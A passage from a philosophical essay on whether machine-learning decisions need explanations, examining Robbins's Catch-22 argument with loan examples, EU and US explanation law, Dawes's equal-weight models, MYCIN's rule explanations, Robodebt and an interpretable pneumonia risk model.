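The comparison with a trial also suggests a different objection. A defendant has the right to speak and present evidence, and few people would give this up even if a court could reach equally accurate verdicts without hearing her. She has an interest in how the court treats her as well as in the result. Several philosophers, whose arguments Buijsman brings together, argue that explanations are needed because of interests like this. Unlike Robbins, who starts from the person using the system, they start from the person the decision is about.

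Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules of an institution well enough to pursue their goals within it, as when an applicant pays off a debt before she applies for a mortgage. They must also be able to hold someone to account for a mistake or an unfair decision. Bram Vaassen appeals to autonomy. He is concerned that people lose the ability to shape their lives according to their own goals if they cannot tell how their choices will affect the decisions others make about them.

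A company or government that uses AI to make decisions about people has power over them. Seth Lazar argues that it must exercise this power with proper authority and through legitimate procedures, even when the results are good. A benevolent official who distributed housing perfectly but answered to nobody would still hold a kind of power that citizens in a democracy have reason to reject.

These arguments support different kinds of explanation. Someone planning a mortgage application needs general information before the decision, while someone who has been refused needs to know what counted against her. To judge whether a bank or a ministry uses its power legitimately, citizens may need to know what the system is for, how well it works and who can correct it. Developers can publish much of this information even when the model is opaque. Buijsman agrees that such documentation lets people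 object to a system as a whole, but thinks it helps them little in contesting a single decision. An applicant may agree with the bank on every fact and still think it drew the wrong conclusion, but she cannot argue against its reasoning until she knows what it was.

The Catch-22 objection is weaker when people use explanations to correct factual errors. Suppose an applicant learns that a bank refused her a loan because of a missed payment, but she never missed one. She can have the record corrected without knowing everything that ought to count in a lending decision.

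None of these arguments shows that an explanation is always worth a loss of accuracy. A patient choosing between a doctor who can explain her diagnosis and a more accurate program that cannot may well prefer the program, since she and the hospital both want the diagnosis to be right. A loan applicant has more need of a way to argue her case, because the bank has its own interest in the outcome and may accept some wrongful refusals to avoid bad loans. The argument from reliability is therefore strongest in medicine, where its defenders find most of their examples, and weaker where an institution weighs its own interests against someone else's.

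### The decisions that the law singles out

European law already gives people some rights over automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only under certain conditions, for example with the person's explicit consent. If they rely on consent, or on the decision being necessary for a contract, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own case.

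The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

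Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if the decision is not fully automated.

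In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not just say that the applicant's credit score was too low. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, so it comes closest to Robbins's idea that the need for an explanation depends on the decision itself. The two European laws also single out decisions by how seriously they affect people, but they add a condition about how the organisation reached the decision, so neither requires an explanation when a bank clerk refuses a loan without using any software.

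### How lenders explain refusals

American lenders use machine learning under this duty, and they used a simple form of it long before neural networks became common. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for factors such as debts, income and length of employment, and the lender approves the loan if the total is high enough. Statisticians fit the points to the records of past borrowers, so the scorecard is a learned model, though a readable one. Regulation B defines a type of credit scoring system that lenders derive from such data.

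The lender can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average. Suppose she scores 15 points for her debts, where the average is 40, and 30 for her length of employment, where the average is 35. She is 25 points below average for debts and 5 below for employment, so the lender names her debts as the main reason. This contradicts the stronger version of Robbins's conclusion, because machine learning has produced a decision that requires an explanation, and the explanation accurately describes what the model did.

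A neural network does not assign separate points to debts and employment, so a lender that uses one has to estimate their contributions with a post-hoc method. The lender then gives the inputs with the largest estimated effect on the score as the reasons in the refusal letter. Lenders do send such letters, so they can produce reasons for an opaque model's refusals, but those reasons may be inaccurate, and the applicant cannot check them.

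Even an accurate letter would fall short of the explanation Robbins wants, which includes all the considerations that contributed to the decision. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the letter names high debts and a short employment history, the applicant learns what she might correct or improve before she applies again. But a loan officer checking that the applicant's neighbourhood played no part would also need to know about the smaller contributions, which the letter may leave out.

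## The Catch-22 argument and its premises

Robbins sets out the Catch-22 objection by imagining that researchers spend millions on a loan model that explains each of its decisions and is as powerful as the opaque model it replaces. He doubts that anyone will achieve this but grants it for the sake of argument, so the objection does not depend on explanations being inaccurate. He argues that even if the explanations were perfect, a bank would have no reason to use machine learning, because anyone who could use them could do without the model.

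### From the novel to the loan model

In Heller's novel, the bombardier Yossarian learns about the catch from Doc Daneeka, the squadron's doctor. The regulations allow an insane man to stop flying missions, but only if he asks. Daneeka explains why this helps nobody: "Anyone who wants to get out of combat duty isn't really crazy." The missions are so dangerous that wanting to stop is a sign of sanity. An airman who asks to stop therefore has to keep flying because he has shown that he is sane, and so does an insane airman who doesn't ask.

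Robbins sees a similar catch in using machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. The model must supply the considerations behind its output, and a person must be able to check that they are acceptable. But he thinks a person who can do this does not need the model. The parallel with the novel is loose, because no airman can be insane in the required sense and also ask to stop, whereas a bank can easily have both an explainable model and a competent loan officer. Robbins claims only that the bank would then not need the model. That depends on how well the bank could decide without it, which is partly a question of fact.

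Robbins illustrates the argument with two explanations. In one, the model refuses a loan application because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood inhabited mainly by dark-skinned people. A loan officer who reads this should reject the model's decision. In the other, the model accepts an application because the applicant has a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent. These considerations seem relevant, so the officer can let the decision stand. To tell the two cases apart, the officer must already have known which considerations are acceptable. In that case, the bank's programmers could have written a program that uses the two ratios and leaves out height and race.

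The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a bank uses machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation, the model must supply the considerations behind each output, and a person must be able to check whether they are acceptable.
2. A person can check this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision.
3. If people know which considerations are acceptable, programmers can write them into a hand-coded program that makes the decision.
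4. If programmers can write such a program, the bank has no need for machine learning.
5. Therefore, if a person can check the model's explanations, the bank has no need for machine learning.

The same argument can take the form of a dilemma. If people know which considerations are acceptable, machine learning is redundant. If they do not, the explanation cannot justify the decision, because nobody can tell whether the considerations in it are good.

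### Where critics and supporters agree

Many supporters of explanations could accept the first two premises. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that an operator who approves an opaque model's output without knowing the reasons for it acts as an instrument of the system. If she learns the reasons, she can compare them with her own principles, adopt them if they are good and reject the output if they are bad. Their example is a bank employee who grants a loan because the applicant has a good ratio of income to debt, a reason that fits her principle of lending only to people who can repay.

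The employee judges the explanation by her own standard, as premise 2 requires. But a programmer could do little with her principle, because it covers why debts matter but not how much debt is too much.

Robbins thinks explanations serve to give the user control. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that they should also give the people affected by a decision good grounds for trusting the system, so these people should receive explanations too. More people then need an explanation, but anyone judging its reasons still needs some idea of what a good reason would be. Cheon agrees that applicants need background knowledge to make such judgements.

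In *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, Herzog (2022) defends explanations by arguing that they strengthen patients' autonomy and the fairness of their treatment, for instance through direct contact between patient and physician. Robbins could accept this and reply that a hand-coded program would bring the same benefits, since it is easy to explain. This reply would work only if programmers can write a program that does the job, as premises 3 and 4 claim.

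### Judging a reason without being able to write the rule

Buijsman rejects premise 3. He argues that people can often judge a decision, and the reasons for it, even though they could not write down the steps for making it. They easily recognise cats and can tell whether someone else has identified one correctly and on the right basis. But general rules for when an object is a cat have proved very difficult to formulate, and cognitive scientists have worked hard to find out how human vision recognises them. People also know what their words mean but still define them poorly. They can tell whether someone drives well and for appropriate reasons, but would struggle to describe in full how to drive. According to Buijsman, researchers turned to machine learning because abilities like these are hard to capture in exact rules.

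The cat example has a weakness, because users can verify the output. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, points out that a user who doubts the label can look at the picture, and that an explanation would add nothing. However, Buijsman's point also covers the basis of the label. For example, one classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the photograph. Anyone told this can see that snow is a bad reason, even if every label so far has been correct, but hardly any of them could write a program that tells wolves from huskies.

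Driving is closer to the decisions that Robbins has in mind, because bad driving harms people. But much of the difficulty in programming it is perception. A programmer can easily write "brake if a child steps into the road", but it is much harder to write rules for recognising a child in a camera image. A loan application lists debts, income and rent as figures, so the programmers can skip this part. The examples of cats and driving therefore refute premise 3 as a general claim, but they do not show that it fails for loans.

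By 2025, Robbins himself says much the same about perception as Buijsman. He writes that people cannot easily say which features an image of a cat must have. He also mentions the recognition of handwritten numbers in 1989, an early success of machine learning. People write numbers in so many ways that nobody could state the patterns as rules. Robbins now says the whole point of machine learning is to find patterns that people cannot put into words. If so, programmers cannot write those patterns into a program, and premise 3 fails for such tasks.

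Robbins draws a different conclusion from the same fact. If people cannot put the model's patterns into words, nobody can check whether an explanation in words is accurate, just as nobody can check a translation from a language that no one reads. This suggests a revised catch, that people can program any pattern they can state but cannot trust an explanation of one they can't. But the second part concerns the accuracy of explanations, which the original argument took for granted. The revised catch also leaves out explanations that are correct but incomplete. A developer who is told that the classifier responds to snow can test this by changing the background of a photograph, even if she never finds out what else the classifier responds to.

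### Five kinds of knowledge

Premise 3 may still hold for loans, where nobody has to recognise anything in a picture. Whether it does depends on what it means to know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins moves between two phrases here. A person must be able to check that the considerations are "acceptable", and machine learning becomes unnecessary once people know which considerations "should be used". A loan officer could know a good deal about what is acceptable without knowing everything that a program should use. At least five kinds of knowledge are involved:

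- *Recognising a bad consideration.* An officer who reads that an applicant's height counted against her knows that this is wrong, even if it had never occurred to her that anyone might use height.
- *Listing the bad considerations in advance.* This is harder, because the list has no end. It would have to include star signs, shoe sizes and the colour of the applicant's front door.
- *Listing the good considerations.* The officer might name income, debts, savings and rent, and forget that the applicant's job is about to end.
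- *Knowing the direction of each good consideration.* A higher income counts in the applicant's favour. An earlier loan is less clear, since it may add to her debts but also show that she has repaid before.
- *Knowing the weights and thresholds.* The officer would have to say how much income makes up for how much debt, and at what point the bank should refuse.

In Robbins's example, the officer only has to recognise a bad consideration to overturn a loan refusal that was due to neighbourhood and height. That ability is not enough to write a lending program, for which the bank needs a list of good considerations with their directions, weights and thresholds. The bank does not need a list of bad considerations, because the program uses only the considerations its programmers include.

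People can agree on what to exclude while disagreeing on how to weigh the rest. Robbins (2025) gives the example of academic hiring, where different committees can reasonably disagree about how much particular considerations matter. Some members may want to use the h-index, a measure of how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them, while others would rather read a sample of the candidate's writing. The same people would easily reject a recommendation that relied on a candidate's star sign.

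*AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a post on OsloMet's blog, endorses Robbins's argument and shows how easily a threshold can be assumed without notice. It considers a loan refused because of high debts. According to the post, anyone who accepts this reason could replace the model with a rule that refuses the loan if the ratio of debt to income exceeds 2 and otherwise grants it. But someone can agree that high debts are a good reason for refusal without agreeing to a limit of 2, and might prefer 1 or 3. The rule would also grant a loan to an applicant with no debts and almost no income. The rule is only an illustration, but any real replacement for the model would also need such numbers, and the bank would have to get them from somewhere.

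### Two rules from the same considerations

Suppose the loan officer has approved three considerations: income, debt payments and rent. She also knows their directions, since income counts for an applicant and the other two count against. Two programmers each write a rule:

- *Rule A:* refuse the loan if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income.
- *Rule B:* refuse the loan if debt payments and rent together exceed 70 per cent of income.

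Anna spends 45 per cent of her income on debts and 20 per cent on rent. Ben spends 35 per cent on debts and 40 per cent on rent.

| Applicant | Debt payments | Rent | Total | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45% | 20% | 65% | Refuse | Accept |
| Ben | 35% | 40% | 75% | Accept | Refuse |

The two rules give opposite answers for both applicants. Under rule A, the bank would explain to Anna that her debt payments are too high for her income. Under rule B, it would explain to Ben that his debt payments and rent are too high for his income. The loan officer has approved every consideration in both explanations and objects to neither, but she cannot work out from this which rule the bank should use. A third programmer might count only half of the rent. Anna would then score 45 + 10 = 55 and Ben 35 + 20 = 55, so the bank would have to treat them alike wherever it set the limit.

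The bank could try to settle this by checking its records. If past borrowers like Anna repaid more often than past borrowers like Ben, that would favour rule B. Doing this systematically for many combinations of debts and rent amounts to fitting a model to examples, which is machine learning. The example shows that machine learning can still be useful after people have decided which considerations to allow. It does not show that the bank needs an opaque model, because the result might be a readable one, like a lender's scorecard.

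A defender of Robbins might answer that both rules are reasonable and that the bank can choose either. Legislators do this when they set a speed limit, and few drivers would insist that 50 kilometres an hour is exactly right. The choice also makes no difference to most applicants. Someone who spends 10 per cent of her income on debts and 20 per cent on rent gets the loan under either rule, and someone who spends 60 and 30 per cent gets it under neither. How much the bank loses by choosing the worse rule depends on how many applicants the two rules would treat differently.

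### What it takes to justify a decision

The distinction between judging an explanation and writing the rules depends on the officer only having to catch bad reasons. But Robbins wants an explanation to give "all (and only)" the considerations that were important for the decision, so that a person can determine whether the decision was justified. Suppose the model refuses an applicant because of her high debts, and this is the complete explanation. High debt is an acceptable reason for refusal, but if the applicant has savings worth ten times her debts, the refusal is a mistake. To notice this, the officer has to know that savings should count in the applicant's favour and roughly how much debt they can offset.

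The programmers need these kinds of knowledge, so by this standard an officer who can fully judge an explanation knows much of what she would need to write the rules. This is probably the best defence of premise 3.

However, the Catch-22 argument applies only when the officer has to confirm that a decision is right. She needs to know much less to reject a decision made for a bad reason. According to Robbins, the principle of explicability is mainly meant to give people control, partly to prevent decisions based on unethical or irrelevant considerations. An officer who can only reject bad reasons has less control than Robbins would like, and she may let through the refusal of the applicant with large savings. But she can still stop a refusal based on race or height, and the bank does not need a complete set of lending rules for that.

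A loan officer who can confirm decisions may still be unable to state a rule for them. She might correctly judge that the applicant with large savings should get the loan, and be right about the next ten applicants, without having a formula that covers them all. Buijsman's objection therefore also applies to a case that doesn't involve perception. To answer it, a defender of Robbins has to show that a program can make these decisions without the officer's sense of how to weigh one fact against another.

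### How well equal weights predict

Some of the best evidence for this comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares expert judges with simple formulas that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A formula is "proper" if its weights are statistically fitted to past cases and "improper" if they are set some other way, most simply by making them all equal. To use equal weights, a researcher first puts the inputs on a common scale, so that a test score out of 800 does not outweigh a grade out of 4. She also has to decide whether each input counts for or against, but not how much it counts.

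Dawes measured success by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For the fitted weights, the table gives the correlation on new cases, because a formula usually does better on the cases it was fitted to.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
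| First-year grades, 90 students in Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers, 111 students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Two groups of judges predicted the Illinois grades, so that row has two figures for them. Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than fitted weights in two of the three comparisons. Fitted weights can do worse because they partly reflect chance patterns in the data, especially when there are few cases. According to Dawes, they may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per input to do better than equal weights. The Illinois data covered 90 students and ten inputs, or nine cases per input.

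Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had also tried keeping the direction of each input but choosing its weight at random, 10,000 times for each prediction. The average correlations were 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39, still higher than the judges'. Most of the predictive power therefore came from knowing which facts mattered and in which direction.

A small calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Take two uncorrelated inputs, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y give double weight to different inputs. Their covariance is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the correlation between them is 4/5, or 0.8. If the inputs are correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the formulas rises to about 0.93, and they rank people in nearly the same order.

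Adding can work even when the true rule is more complicated. In one experiment that Dawes cites, people estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had calculated these values by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products, so each feature's effect depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the features still correlated with the true values at 0.97.

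Dawes also discusses a study in which Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Fitted formulas achieved about 78 per cent on new cases, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, achieved 80 per cent. Only nine of the officers did better than that ratio. Dawes chose the ratio after the study, so the comparison may overstate its accuracy, but it suggests that a bank can lose little by replacing its officers' judgement with a very crude rule.

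Equal weights may also help when people disagree about priorities. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do and had ballistics experts rate the available types. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these goals, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause injury. The weights were perhaps not decisive, since the new bullet was better in both respects. But the case shows that people can build a rule from considerations they agree on without first settling their dispute about weights.

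These results give Robbins a good reply. A bank that knows which considerations are relevant and which way each one counts may not need to know their exact weights. As Dawes and Corrigan put it, the bank has to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

### The limits of equal weights

The reply is weaker when there are many records. In the prediction with the most cases, 861 patients with 11 test scores each, fitted weights were clearly better than equal weights. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, against 0.34, and so accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation, against 12. A large lender with records of many thousands of loans is closer to this case than to the 90 students in Illinois. Dawes also compared equal weights only with other weighted sums, so his results don't show whether a neural network would predict repayment better still.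 If it would, premise 4 would fail, because the bank would have a reason to want the model even though it could write a program.

Equal weights also require that more of an input always points towards the same outcome, whatever the other inputs are. A lender might be wary of applicants who have never borrowed and also of those who have borrowed from ten banks at once, so the number of past loans would not meet this condition. The programmers could replace it with an input that does, such as the number of missed payments. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and preparing inputs in this way but bad at combining them. But with hundreds of inputs, whose effects may depend on one another, it becomes hard to know whether each one meets the condition.

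Setting a threshold is a separate problem from ranking people. A correlation measures how well a formula ranks them, and Dawes defends this measure by pointing out that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with twenty places wants the best twenty applicants, so it only needs a ranking. A bank willing to lend to everyone who is likely to repay also needs a limit. Rule B already gives debts and rent equal weight, but nothing in Dawes's results favours a limit of 70 per cent. At 60 per cent the bank would refuse both Anna and Ben, and at 80 per cent it would accept both. The bank can use its records to estimate how many bad loans to expect at each limit, but someone there has to decide how many are too many.

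Finally, someone has to supply a formula's inputs. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula fitted to the recorded features did. The formula combined the features better than the doctors did, but it still needed the doctors to identify them. Programmers who wanted to replace the doctors altogether would have to write rules for reading a biopsy, and Buijsman's objection applies in full to such rules.

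### Tasks for which machine learning is redundant

Robbins's claim that machine learning is redundant is most plausible when the relevant facts are already on a form, people know whether each one counts for or against, and there are too few records for fitted weights to add much. A small lender or a university department choosing among applicants may be in this position. Sometimes a hand-coded rule is the only option. Dawes gives the example of a department that wants to admit students who will fulfil their potential as professionals. It could not measure this until at least twenty years after they finished their doctorates, so it would have no outcomes to fit a model to, but it could still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation.

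The claim is less plausible for a large lender with dozens of inputs. Its staff can decide which inputs to allow and can recognise a bad reason, but they may need the records to find out how much each input should count. A small gain in accuracy can also matter to a bank that makes thousands of loans. The bank then has a use for machine learning, although a readable learned model may work as well as an opaque one.

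The claim that anyone who can judge a model's reasons could write a program to do its task fails for images, speech and driving. A physician may know that a hospital's stamp in the corner of a brain scan is no sign of a tumour, and reject a diagnosis that relied on it, without being able to write a program that finds tumours. The same is true of malignant moles. Robbins sees no need for an explanation there, but the brain scan example shows that one can be useful, provided that it correctly reports what the model relied on.

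## Hand-written rules and readable learned models

If the bank gives up machine learning, it has to write its own lending rules. Robbins (2019) considers such hand-coded programs "inherently explicable" because the code makes the reasons for each decision explicit. Researchers had examined this idea decades earlier, when they built programs to advise doctors and found that doctors wanted reasons for the advice.

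The philosopher John Haugeland coined the term "good old-fashioned AI" in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He used it for a theory of the mind as well as a way of programming. According to this theory, thinking is manipulating symbols by rules, so a computer that manipulated the right symbols in the right way would be thinking. Robbins uses the term only for the way of programming, which a bank can adopt without a view about what thinking is.

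### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Programmers and physicians together wrote its several hundred if-then rules. Rule 037, for example, deals with a bacterium that is rod-shaped, gives a negative result in a standard staining test and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule's conclusion is that the bacterium probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A number attached to this conclusion, 0.8, expresses how strongly the evidence supports it.

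MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that runs as follows:

1. The program has to identify a bacterium. It tries rule 003, which requires the bacterium's family.
2. To find the family, it tries rule 037, which requires knowing whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
3. It has no rule that could settle this, so it asks the doctor.

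The program stored these steps in a "history tree" and recorded which rules had succeeded or failed. If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, it went one step up the tree and printed rule 037 in English, marking the conditions it had already established. If she typed WHY again, it printed rule 003. The command HOW went down the tree. When the doctor asked how the program had concluded that the bacterium could live with or without oxygen, it cited rule 027. When she asked about the staining test, it reported that she had entered the result herself, in reply to question 11.

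MYCIN partly supports Robbins. It explained its advice by printing the rules it had used, so its explanations could not misstate the grounds for that advice, as a post-hoc explanation of a neural network can. A doctor who spotted an error in rule 037 had therefore found a real fault in the program.

### The reason behind a rule

The computer scientist William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He found that students could read a rule and still not understand it. His main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

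MYCIN could print its rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but it had no record of why the rule was correct. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) supplies the missing reasons. In a young child, the drug settles in the growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth. This is an undesirable change to the body, so doctors should not prescribe it. Each step could be explained in more detail, down to the chemistry of the drug, so someone has to decide how much detail a reader needs.

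The reason behind a rule matters most in unusual cases. Suppose a child has an infection that may kill her, and tetracycline would cure it. A doctor who knows that MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children protects their teeth may decide to break it. Without that reason, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or stop her heart. The doctor can see that MYCIN based its decision on the patient's age, but this is a poor basis for deciding whether to overrule the program.

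A printed rule can also mislead. One of MYCIN's rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain, applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they included the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question. A reader might wrongly conclude that age made certain bacteria more likely.

The numbers in the rules have a similar problem. According to Clancey, many of them combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. A value of 0.4 might mean that a bacterium is fairly common, or that it is rare but too dangerous to leave untreated. The physician who chose the number made a judgement about acceptable risk that nobody can recover by reading the rule.

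Robbins could reply that the reasons for the tetracycline rule exist, in textbooks and in the minds of the people who wrote it, and that the programmers could have written them down. With a neural network, there may be no such reasons to write down. This is an advantage of hand-coded AI, but the code alone explains a decision only to people who already know why the rules are there.

### An attempt to record the reasons

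William Swartout, a computer scientist working at MIT, tried to build the missing reasons into the program. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares a program like MYCIN to a cake recipe. A cook can follow the recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can give good advice without any record of why its rules make sense.

Swartout worked with the Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of a common heart drug. In 1979 he had medical students and doctors in training run the program and say aloud any questions they had. Some asked how it calculated a number, which it could answer by translating its code into English. Others asked why its advice was reasonable. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. That fact had guided the programmers, but the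 program could do its calculations without it.

In Swartout's system, XPLAIN, people no longer wrote the advisory program directly. They supplied two kinds of knowledge, and a second program used them to write the first:

- The *domain model* contains facts. For example, too much digitalis can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and a low level of potassium in the blood makes this more likely.
- The *domain principles* contain general methods. One such method is to check for anything that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and, if it is present, to lower the dose.

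XPLAIN combined the method with the facts and produced code that lowers the dose if the patient's potassium is too low. It also recorded how it had arrived at that code. If a doctor asked why potassium mattered, the system could trace the record back to the dangerous heart rhythm.

Swartout rebuilt large parts of the Digitalis Advisor in this way. But the justifications could draw only on the facts and methods that people had supplied. XPLAIN also could not help when a user misunderstood a question. One person in the 1979 trial did not know how to answer when asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because it was abnormal but not changing. The approach also required more from experts than MYCIN had, because they had to state the reasons for their rules as well as the rules.

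### Getting experts to state their rules

Clancey reports that when his group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they normally went through. He thinks they had no need to go through the steps between a child's age and the choice of drug, because those steps are the same for every patient.

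Stating the rules was also hard. One of MYCIN's rules uses the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain to distinguish types of meningitis. An expert's summary was that he thought of a viral infection if the value was below 40, and of a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one if it was above 100. MYCIN's rule divides the protein values into five ranges and gives each several weights. Below 41, it counts 0.7 in favour of a viral infection and 0.5 against a bacterial one. At 300 or more, it counts 0.6 against a viral infection and 0.4 in favour of a bacterial one. The expert's summary includes no weights and leaves out the values between 40 and 100. He knew what low and high values suggested, but the programmers also needed exact thresholds and weights.

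Ten years after his article, Clancey wrote in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that his group had misunderstood its own work. The programmers and physicians had been constructing new models of disease together, though the group had thought the programmers were only writing down knowledge stored in the experts' heads. The team spent much of 1975 to 1977 devising and testing ways to represent several samples taken from the same part of the body at different times. When Clancey's group later reorganised the rules for teaching, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what each rule was for.

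Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set by questioning experts in plant disease, and a program learned the other from 290 diagnosed cases. They described each diseased plant by 35 features, such as the season and the condition of the leaves. On 340 other cases, the experts' rules ranked the correct disease first 72 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the learned rules. Both sets were if-then rules that a person could read.

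These projects partly support the premise that people who know the relevant considerations can program them. The physicians and programmers built a working system, and according to Clancey several formal evaluations confirmed that it performed well, but building it took years. The soybean experts also knew which features mattered, yet a program found better rules than they could state. Machine learning was therefore not redundant, even though people knew the considerations and could program them without it.

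Writing rules would be easier for a bank than it was for MYCIN's developers, because the bank only has to choose between two answers and may do well enough with equal weights. The bank would have to compare its rules with learned ones to find out how much it loses by writing them itself.

### A plain rule that nobody stopped

A rule that anyone can understand may still do great harm. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme relied on simple arithmetic, with no machine learning.

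A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The tax office's records of what employers had paid her often showed only a total for the year. The scheme spread this total evenly over the year and compared the fortnightly average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher and she did not supply evidence such as payslips, the scheme calculated a debt.

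In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she receives benefits and correctly reports that she has no income. Her earnings for the year are 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000. Dividing that by 26 fortnights gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. With an average income of A$500, she should have received 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this makes a debt of 13 × 200 = A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The average would give the right answer if her income had been the same all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year usually don't have a steady income.

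A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme and, in its July 2023 report, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The Federal Court judge in a class action over the scheme put the unlawful demands at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people.

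Robodebt is consistent with the claim that hand-coded AI is explicable. Anyone who saw the rule could work out how it had produced the debt, and the woman in the example could then point to the mistake at once. But to contest the debt, she would have had to learn that the government had averaged her income, and then find payslips that might be several years old. Officials who understood the averaging knew enough to object to it, but the government kept using it for years.

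This limits what the bank would gain by replacing an opaque model with its own rules. Its loan officers could see why the program refused an applicant, but they would still need authority to change the decision and managers who acted on their objections. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to ask for a review, and that the government make the rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Both proposals would apply equally to a learned model.

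### The pneumonia model and asthma

A bank or hospital can also fit a readable model to its records. Robbins set this option aside in his 2019 argument, but medical researchers had already used such a model to find a dangerous mistake.

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network made some of the best predictions. However, another program had used the same data to produce readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying.

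Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody would notice, so they decided against using it on patients.

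Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used records of about 14,000 patients and a generalised additive model, in which each input makes a separate contribution to the prediction:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

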